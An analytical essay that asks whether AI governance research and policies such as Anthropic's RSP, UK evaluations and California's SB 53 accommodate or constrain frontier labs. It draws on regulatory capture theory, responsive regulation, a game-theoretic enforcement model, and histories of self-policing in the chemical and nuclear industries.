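# Does AI governance research accommodate frontier labs or constrain them?

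## What the charge says and how defenders answer it

AI governance research is the study of which rules and institutions should govern artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The researchers work in universities, institutes such as GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), groups that test models, such as the nonprofit METR, government bodies, and the labs' own policy teams. Researchers from these different organizations often write together. For example, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules aimed at a model's training become less effective as more of the model's capability comes from sources other than training. Their co-authors include Jonas Freund of GovAI and Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI and later joined Google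 DeepMind.

Critics say that this closeness has shaped the results, and that the proposals mainly make continued scaling, the training of ever larger and more capable models, look responsible. Defenders answer that only policy the companies accept gets adopted, and that governments can tighten it later. Two terms are central to the disagreement. *Accommodation* is policy that leaves a company's decisions to train and release models largely unchanged. *Constraint* is policy that can change such a decision against the company's wishes, and that the company cannot rewrite or judge alone.

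Three kinds of policy are in dispute. A voluntary framework is a company's own published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The earliest is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2026) calls "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". An evaluation regime tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute runs such tests on the labs' models. Incremental regulation turns modest, familiar practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something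 the public can monitor and enforce. SB 53 enforces frameworks that the companies write, and those frameworks rely on evaluations to show when stronger safeguards are due, so a weakness in the tests also weakens the law.

### Motive, dependence and effect

People who make the charge mean at least three different things by it, and they often slide from one to another.

The motive version of the charge is that researchers or their funders knowingly serve the labs. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt frontier development, has made this charge. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), she publicly accused Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder in AI safety, of not funding PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Proving this would take evidence of motive, such as internal messages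 or testimony. A refused grant is weak evidence, because a funder who just thought a pause was unattainable would also refuse.

The dependence version of the charge holds that access, money and career prospects narrow what even sincere researchers propose. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists (a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety), argues that "sincerity is not a firewall against structural capture". The mechanism it describes is selection. Donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares will tend to support work compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, without anyone having to give instructions. On this view, funding becomes capture once it weakens the recipient's ability to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if the recipient never has such findings to publish. The post says its argument would be refuted if,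 within five years, more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and the recipients' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, does accept money from large labs. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. To treat heavy reliance on one grantmaker as reliance on a lab, a critic would also have to show that the grantmaker favours the lab.

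In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI makes the related complaint that most AI policy organisations avoid telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of human extinction, partly because their community is "intertwined with AI companies". Alfour blames a dynamic rather than any single person or group. One commenter nonetheless read this claim about dependence as one about motives, and said it called everyone in the more cautious organisations "somehow morally corrupt".

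The effect version of the charge is that the proposals legitimize scaling, whatever anyone intends. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives it the most careful academic form. The paper argues that companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has crossed a danger line, which makes if-then commitments (promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability) look dependable. The same companies present the science of evaluation as young, so binding law looks premature and more research looks like the sensible next step. In the paper's account, that research then gives evaluations more authority, and the voluntary commitments look sufficient again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 against SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, by calling the science's youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

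Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that the safety tools fail to protect anyone. They also don't need to show that Amodei was insincere, since evaluations can be both the best instrument available and too immature to write into law. But the effect version of the charge does need some reason to think that legislators would have done more had the frameworks not existed, and quotations from company letters cannot provide one.

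Evidence for one version of the charge does little to support the others. For example, in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund assessed the policy Anthropic issued in February 2026, which dropped the company's promise to pause when safeguards were not ready. They write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation. They also report that their initial reaction was "rather negative" and became more positive on closer study, which a suspicious reader will see as deference. GovAI's ties to the labs bear on whether its researchers can speak freely, but not on whether this verdict is correct or made any legislator less willing to act.

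### Two accusations with one name

Both sides of the wider AI debate accuse their opponents of "regulatory capture", but they mean opposite things by it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leaves the public no worse off.

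In the older sense of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, established firms want strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep rivals out. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", and he had roughly this sense in mind. In the other sense, firms want weak rules or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared that outcome more. The charge against governance research also fits the second sense, because critics say the proposals require too little of the labs.

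Someone who holds both accusations at once can read a lab's support for a bill as an attempt to shut out competitors, and its opposition or amendments as an attempt to escape regulation, so nothing the lab does can count against the accusations. SB 53 gives some support to each reading. Anthropic backed the bill and, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, said it would formalize what Anthropic and other AI companies already did. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade body Chamber of Progress opposed it, and amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

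A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to codify its existing practice, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors must catch up. Such a law accommodates the company while constraining its competitors. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "industry" has captured a rule without naming the firm.

The industry's money is also divided. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared Anthropic's gift to the advocacy group Public First with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a political action committee, planned to spend on supporters of lighter regulation. In July Anthropic (2026) raised its total to $40 million and said that the group could not use either donation to influence elections. A lab's support for regulation and its rivals' hostility to it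 can therefore both be real, though the spending doesn't show which rules serve the public.

### The feasibility argument

The critics agree more about the problem than about the remedy. Academics such as Yew and Judge want regulators to look past technical tools to the business incentives behind them. Elmore wants development to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, dismisses company policies as empty in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Watchdogs want outside standards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), written for the Midas Project, points to financial auditing, where a separate board under a federal regulator writes the accounting rules.

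The defenders are a mixed group too, and some of them have no cause to love the labs. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argues in *California’s new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don’t have to clash* (2025) that legislators can pass safety law that also protects innovation. In the same autumn OpenAI was sending subpoenas to safety nonprofits, Encode among them. The fullest defence, however, comes from inside a lab. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent scaling policies in 2023 and led the writing of Anthropic's third version, set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Reduced to steps, the defenders' case runs roughly as follows:

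1. A safety policy reduces risk only if a company or a legislature adopts it.
2. While political will is weak, legislatures will mostly require what companies already do, or could do without losing much speed.
3. Policies of that kind still reduce risk.
4. Adopting them now does not make stricter rules less likely later, and may make them easier to pass.
5. Therefore governance researchers should work mainly on policies that the labs can live with.

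The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Karnofsky bases that premise on policy discussions in which officials cared "enormously" about what was feasible without slowing the industry, though he adds that this may not last. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that rejecting SB 1047 or New York's similar RAISE Act in favour of federal action makes sense only if the objector can describe a better law and has reason to expect Congress to offer it. The commentary was addressed to people who thought the state bills went too far or came from the wrong level of government, but the same test applies to people who think such bills are too weak.

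Alfour offers a counterexample. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction and binding rules. The group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers anyway, and 112 supported its campaign. A commenter replied that only 35 of them sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and that 33 members had recently signed a motion about chatbots. Signing also commits a politician to very little. The campaign is decent evidence that the experts were wrong about what lawmakers would listen to, but poor evidence of what they would enact over the labs' objections. The premise is also somewhat circular, because political will depends partly on what researchers ask for. If they ask only for what already looks achievable, nobody finds out how much lawmakers would accept.

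Karnofsky supports the third premise with a concrete case. Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believes this would not have happened without something very like the RSP, because the policy made the goal common knowledge across the company, but he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. He is an insider judging his own project, though the mechanism is believable.

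Events can test only the fourth premise. In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that company practice would serve as a floor for regulation if political will turned out strong, and thought it might be the best on offer if political will turned out weak. That forecast fails only if the will to regulate exists and legislators treat company practice as a ceiling, which is what one would expect from Yew and Judge's argument.

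Karnofsky also concedes more than his critics tend to notice. He writes that the aim should be "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and he does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly because of a policy like this. So he and the pause advocates nearly agree about how little voluntary frameworks restrain scaling, but they disagree about whether anything stronger was ever available.

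### What counts as constraint

A constraint must be able to change a release decision, and a rule that looks able to do so on paper may fail in practice. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually clear threshold, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher recounts that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. No outsider had the authority to overrule it. Whether a rule constrains a lab therefore also depends on who can rewrite it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

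Most of the material needed to apply these questions to the three examples comes from Williams and Freund on the RSP, Yew and Judge on the British institute, and Gallagher on SB 53.

| | Can it change a release decision? | Who can rewrite it? | Who checks it? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3 | Doubtful, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic; a third party reviews procedure once a year | Reputation |
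| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Only if the company acts on the results | The institute and the company, by agreement | The institute, often without publishing its findings | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Only through the company's own framework | The legislature (the law); the company (its framework) | The company, with no independent verification | Up to $1 million per violation |

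The penalty looks small next to OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. SB 53 still goes further than the RSP, because a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. How much this constrains the company depends on what it chose to put in the framework.

Accommodation in this sense can still be useful. Anthropic's defences against weapons queries may well have made its models safer without affecting its launch decisions. Not every constraint is wise, either. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball sees it as a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little, because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Even if Ball is right, the law still leaves the decision to release a model with the company that built it.

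## Theories of capture and of cooperative regulation, 1971–2008

Both sides of the AI dispute rely on older ideas about regulators and firms. The suspicion that industries shape their own rules goes back to work on American oil, airlines and trucking in the early 1970s. The defenders' plan, to start with what firms accept and tighten later, most closely resembles *responsive regulation*, a theory of enforcement from 1992. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, who developed the theory, set strict conditions on cooperation, and capture was one of their main worries.

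### How industries acquire regulation

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. This challenged the view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can coerce people in ways no private firm can, and an industry may want to use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) or enforce fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

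Stigler argued that democracies put up with this because information and organisation cost money. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year, but each voter's share was too small to justify the effort of studying the subject, while the oil companies had a strong incentive to study it. ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and cannot win office with the support of people who only mildly dislike each favour.

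Stigler's best evidence concerns the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted trucks kept small. He predicted higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler admitted were "not robust". More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant.

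The trucking result also fits Stigler's headline thesis less well than it first appears to. The limits hurt the industry they applied to and benefited railways and farmers. The condition of the roads, a public concern, also mattered. This looks more like a contest among several interests than the regulated industry getting its way. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article, Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although scholars have identified him with it ever since.

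Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, states it less absolutely. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he grants that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which an established company can afford far more easily than a small one.

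Stigler thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who served the industry they regulated. He argued that reformers would get a different commission only if they changed its political support and ended the practice of rewarding commissioners for services to the industry. On this account the sincerity of the people involved hardly matters, which bears on the charge against governance researchers.

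### Weaker rules and shared outlooks

Later scholars paid more attention to firms that want weak rules or none. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), called capture by such firms "corrosive". In the same volume, James Kwak described "cultural" capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles, even if nobody offers them anything.

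Ayres and Braithwaite had already suggested something similar, that citizens of a capitalist economy may identify business interests with their own. They also offered a more mundane explanation, that regulators like a quiet working life and find fighting unpleasant. Neither requires the firm to spend money, so an investigator who looks for lobbying expenditure will miss both. Cultural capture is also very hard to prove, because a captured official behaves much like one who agrees with the industry for good reasons.

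### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted to settle a long dispute between people who thought firms obey only when punished and people who trusted persuasion. Braithwaite had spent years watching inspectors in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He had seen some nursing homes agree to costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and others cut corners whenever they could. The book also cites Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price control office during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment.

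Firms that comply only when it benefits them will take advantage of a regulator who only persuades. But a regulator who punishes first insults well-meaning firms, spends its budget in court and teaches the industry to look for loopholes. It also can't easily tell the two kinds of firm apart, since the same manager may be conscientious one month and greedy the next.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a regulator try its responses in order, starting with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. When the firm reforms, the regulator forgives it and goes back to persuasion. They drew this as a pyramid because most regulation should happen at the bottom. A second pyramid applies to whole industries and runs from self-regulation up to detailed government rules with automatic punishment.

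They also claimed that a harsher top makes the gentle bottom work better, for several reasons:

- A firm that resists has to consider where resistance will end, even if the next step is only a letter.
- The steps in between make the threat believable. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it over a minor breach, and the station knows this.
- Firms often gain by delaying and haggling. Penalties that rise with delay remove the gain.
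- A threat in the background leaves room for managers to think of themselves as responsible people. Constant small fines push the threat into the foreground, which was Ayres and Braithwaite's complaint about American workplace safety inspectors.

The supporting evidence was suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns". However, the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An unused sanction may be an effective deterrent, or the regulator may be too timid or too friendly to use it.

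The second level of the industry pyramid is *enforced self-regulation*, which Braithwaite had proposed in 1982. Each firm writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the firm enforces them. The state intervenes if the firm fails to do so. This is meant to combine the firm's knowledge of its own operations with public control over the standard. Public approval is essential because the firm could otherwise write rules that require nothing of it. California's SB 53 provides for public enforcement but not public approval.

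### Regulator and firm as a repeated game

The case for trying persuasion first rests partly on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly. The firm chooses whether to comply with the spirit of a rule or evade it, while the regulator chooses whether to be flexible or enforce the rule to the letter. In Scholz's example of a polluting plant, cooperation by both sides removes 100 tons of sulphur and costs the firm $2 million, while evasion met with strict enforcement removes only 75 tons and costs it $3 million.

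Simpler numbers make the logic easier to follow. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm should evade, because evading gets it 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is flexible and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict. The regulator should be strict for the same reason, for instance by insisting on the officially required equipment even when a firm has already cut its pollution by an inventive method. Both therefore get 1 when they could have had 3.

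Repetition can change this. Axelrod (2000), a political scientist who studied how cooperation arises among selfish players, describes a strategy called *tit for tat*, in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the regulator plays this way, and let *w* be the weight the firm gives the next round compared with the present one.

A firm that cheats once and then returns to compliance gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. In the next round it complies while the regulator punishes it, so it gets 0 instead of 3. Payoffs then return to normal. The firm therefore gains nothing by cheating if 3*w* is at least 2, that is, if *w* is at least two thirds.

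A firm that cheats for ever also gains 2 today, but it then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Its total loss is 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which cancels the gain once *w* reaches one half. Deterring a firm from cheating once and then making amends requires a higher *w*, so the threshold is two thirds. Because the payoffs are symmetrical, the same threshold applies to the regulator.

The weight *w* covers both impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next round. If a firm values the next round at 90% of the present one and sees a 70% chance that it will happen, then *w* is 0.63 and cooperation narrowly fails. A harsher penalty makes cooperation easier to sustain, which is a simple form of the argument for the big gun. If the punished round were worth −1 to the firm instead of 0, a weight of one half would be enough.

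This assumes that the regulator notices the cheating. If it notices only with probability *q*, the expected loss from cheating once falls to 3*qw*. A regulator that catches fewer than two breaches in three then cannot sustain cooperation at these payoffs, however patient the firm is. It would need heavier penalties or better information. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly argue that watchdog groups without access to the facts will sometimes punish firms that comply and spare firms that cheat, and that both mistakes make cheating more attractive.

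### Why cooperation breeds capture, and the third player

The Australian study found that regulators were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. The theory of repeated games predicts this, because each condition makes a regulator and a firm more likely to deal with each other again. But capture theory predicts it too. Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that long relationships allow trust to grow but also let a firm find out slowly and safely whether an official is open to influence. The usual precautions, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, would destroy the cooperation along with the corruption.

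They modelled capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. A captured regulator gives some weight *a* to the firm's payoff and the remaining weight to its own. With the numbers above, it gets 5*a* if it stays flexible while the firm cheats and 1 if it punishes the firm, so it will tolerate cheating once *a* exceeds one fifth. A regulator can therefore care almost four times as much about its public duty as about the firm and still let the firm cheat.

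Some sympathy for the firm can be useful. Once *a* exceeds two fifths, the regulator no longer wants to be strict with a firm that complies. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" when it moves the two sides from mutual hostility to cooperation. But at these payoffs, harmful capture takes less influence than efficient capture, and the firm prefers it because it gets 5 instead of 3. Other payoffs can reverse which kind takes less influence, but the firm still prefers harmful capture.

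Their remedy was *tripartism*, which adds a public-interest group as a third party to regulation. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law. In workplace safety, the simplest case, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting afterwards, receives the report, and can take the company to court if the inspector does nothing. Most Australian states had been moving in this direction.

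Tripartism makes capture harder. If several public interest groups take part, the firm has to win over all of them as well as the regulator, for no greater gain. A group that the firm wins over may also lose its place to a rival. Ayres and Braithwaite warned, however, that legal rights alone would achieve little. Tripartism fails where the weaker party has neither power nor information, so the state may have to pay for lawyers and technical experts.

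The main worry about the third player is that it may be too aggressive. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that he had measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They added that groups shut out of negotiations have little to aim for except symbolic victories, and would behave better with a real share of power. Both replies are plausible, but neither provides a successful test of tripartism, and Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for it "purely theoretical". In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) report further concerns that people would dispute whom the groups represent, that decisions might stall, and that the groups might turn into shadow regulators.

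### When politics removes the top of the pyramid

Christine Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, examined how the theory worked in practice at the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which had adopted the pyramid as policy. She studied four of the commission's most successful cases against cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices or divide up a market, and drew on 83 interviews with officials, lawyers and business people.

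The fines were too small to deter anyone. In one case the cartel's estimated profits were more than twice the penalties, and in another more than fifty times. The commission therefore also relied on publicity, long investigations and demands that firms admit wrongdoing. This got results, as when the freight company TNT settled in a single afternoon for A$6 million after earlier attempts had failed. TNT then announced that it had settled for purely commercial reasons and accepted no guilt.

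Many executives did not regard price-fixing as immoral and resented a regulator who treated them as wrongdoers. Large companies complained to ministers. The government did not reappoint the deputy commissioner, gave the chairman a shorter final term than usual, and then chose a successor whom business found more acceptable. Parker calls this the compliance trap, in which a regulator without political support can either go easy on firms and change nothing or press them hard and lose its power.

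This is Stigler's point about political support, which was mostly in the background in the pyramid theory. It also matters for the promise to tighten rules later, because firms at the bottom of a pyramid can lobby to remove the severe penalties at its top. Parker still thought the theory a good guide. She wanted regulators to refuse settlements that offenders can disown afterwards, and to have criminal penalties available because they show that the law is serious. Her case also suggests that the trap can weaken over time. The Australian government announced in 2004 that it would make cartel conduct a crime, which she says had been virtually unthinkable twenty or thirty years earlier.

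### Rare disasters, hidden breaches and fairness

Baldwin and Black collected a different set of objections, partly from their own study of British environmental and farming regulators. The most serious is that a regulator facing catastrophic risks may have to start near the top of the pyramid. Under tit for tat, the regulator punishes a breach in the following round, which is too late if the first breach does irreparable harm. Defenders of the theory reply that persuasion should come first wherever possible, because firms comply more willingly when they think the regulator is fair. Ayres and Braithwaite also insisted on sanctions that stop a dangerous firm from operating at all, but neither reply shows how a regulator could safely wait for the first offence.

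Other objections concern the game's assumptions. Some regulators rarely meet the same firm twice. Others share responsibility with several agencies, so a firm receives conflicting signals. Regulators also cannot escalate their response to a breach they have not detected. In sea fishing, inspectors can check only a very small proportion of boats and landings, and auditors found it impossible to determine how many breaches went undetected.

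The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that the approach can be unfair. Because the regulator responds to a firm's attitude, a company that does serious harm and then cooperates may be treated more leniently than one that argues over a trivial breach. Guidelines can limit this, but they also remove some of the flexibility that made the approach attractive.

Braithwaite has since changed the theory in response to such criticism. In the revised version, regulators should still begin by negotiating, but their next step should depend on the firm. Virtuous firms get more dialogue, calculating ones get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones lose their licences. Baldwin and Black go further and want regulators to consider how firms think, the institutions around them, how regulatory tools interact and the regulator's own performance, and to adjust as any of these change. They acknowledge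 the worry that regulators may lack the time and money for this much analysis.

### What the tests found

Scholz's comparison of American states counted against labour involvement but gave some support to the rest of the theory. States that cooperated with most employers and concentrated firm enforcement on the worst offenders prevented injuries more effectively. Parker and Nielsen (2011) later tested the theory on businesses' dealings with the Australian competition regulator. Their findings also supported it, but only a minority of the businesses saw the regulator as responsive. Because the agency had publicly committed itself to the pyramid, this result suggests that the approach is hard to carry out even for a willing regulator.

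John Braithwaite, the theory's inventor, lists more recent work that he counts as evidence of its success on his website's *Responsive Regulation* page, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime and a study of company disclosure rules. He narrowed one of his central claims in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), where he accepts that tough sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid do not always push enforcement down towards persuasion, because violence at the top can be counterproductive.

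The tests by Scholz and by Parker and Nielsen cover workplace injuries and competition law, where breaches are common enough for regulators to learn from them. The results are much less informative about an industry where the worst outcome has never happened and the regulator might get only one chance to respond.

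## How self-policing worked in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation, 1979–2020

A single failure at a chemical plant, in a nuclear reactor or on an airliner can kill hundreds of people or more, so these industries are closer than price-fixing to what people fear from AI. In each of them, companies partly policed their own safety. Critics of voluntary AI frameworks can cite the chemical industry, whose programme did not measurably speed up its members' cuts in pollution, while defenders can point to nuclear power, where an industry body became a more intrusive inspector than the government. Aviation is harder for either side to use, because self-policing there lasted for decades before it failed badly.

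### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public made little distinction between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the carelessness of others. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how much and by what means, so it might have met the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year.

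King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution faster than other firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities because they tended to be large companies.

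King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by hazard, so that a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon, counted for more than a pound of food colouring. They based the weights on how large an accidental spill must be to require emergency action under federal rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what each facility would normally emit given its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

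Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It was not significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, a test that relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

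After Responsible Care began, non-member companies sped up their emissions cuts more than members did. King and Lenox adjusted for size and other differences and found that the yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990 at non-member companies, but by less than 2 at member companies. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period, but this is poor evidence that the programme worked, because members were improving hardly any faster than they had before it began.

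King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Membership also protected poor performers, because all members looked alike from outside and a company could say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. The programme existed to protect the industry's reputation, which the association could also do by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

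This explanation is plausible but goes further than the data. No member ever faced real sanctions, so the study could not compare programmes with and without them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The statistical models explain less than a tenth of the variation in improvement between firms.

Other assessments of Responsible Care differed. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report by the Australian environmental lawyer Neil Gunningham, had already identified weaknesses in the programme and recommended replacing it with a tripartite approach. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, considered the programme a success and attributed this to peer pressure among executives, but it offered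 no emissions data to support that judgement.

The industry eventually changed the programme. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*), a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. If so, independent researchers using public data had put more pressure on the industry than its own association had.

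### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced American utilities that one badly run plant could ruin them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Drawing on well over 100 interviews, Rees (1994) found in *Hostages of Each Other* that safety practices had been appalling before the accident, and he credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. As his title suggests, companies cooperated because each one's future depended on how the others ran their plants.

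The National Commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for a single visit and never came from the company being inspected. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators did.

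Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer also considered the grades and charged well-run plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

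INPO did not publish its grades, but it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, when it found serious problems at a plant. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors had reported pervasive safety problems since 1984 and found employees asleep on the job. Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology* quotes a letter in which INPO's president told the company that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". The company's response did not satisfy INPO. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

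INPO had thus acted against one of its members, which the chemical association had never done. However, the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed their plant. King and Lenox report that Rees later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and they suspect that INPO succeeded because of it.

How far the NRC leaned on INPO in return is disputed. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted intrusive inspection of its management, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's initiatives. But *Nuclear regulation* (1991), by the congressional auditors at GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. In 1993 a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader compared the NRC's findings with what it said were confidential INPO findings, and concluded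 that the agency had "abandoned tough regulation", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC replied that INPO listed more problems because its inspections went beyond safety.

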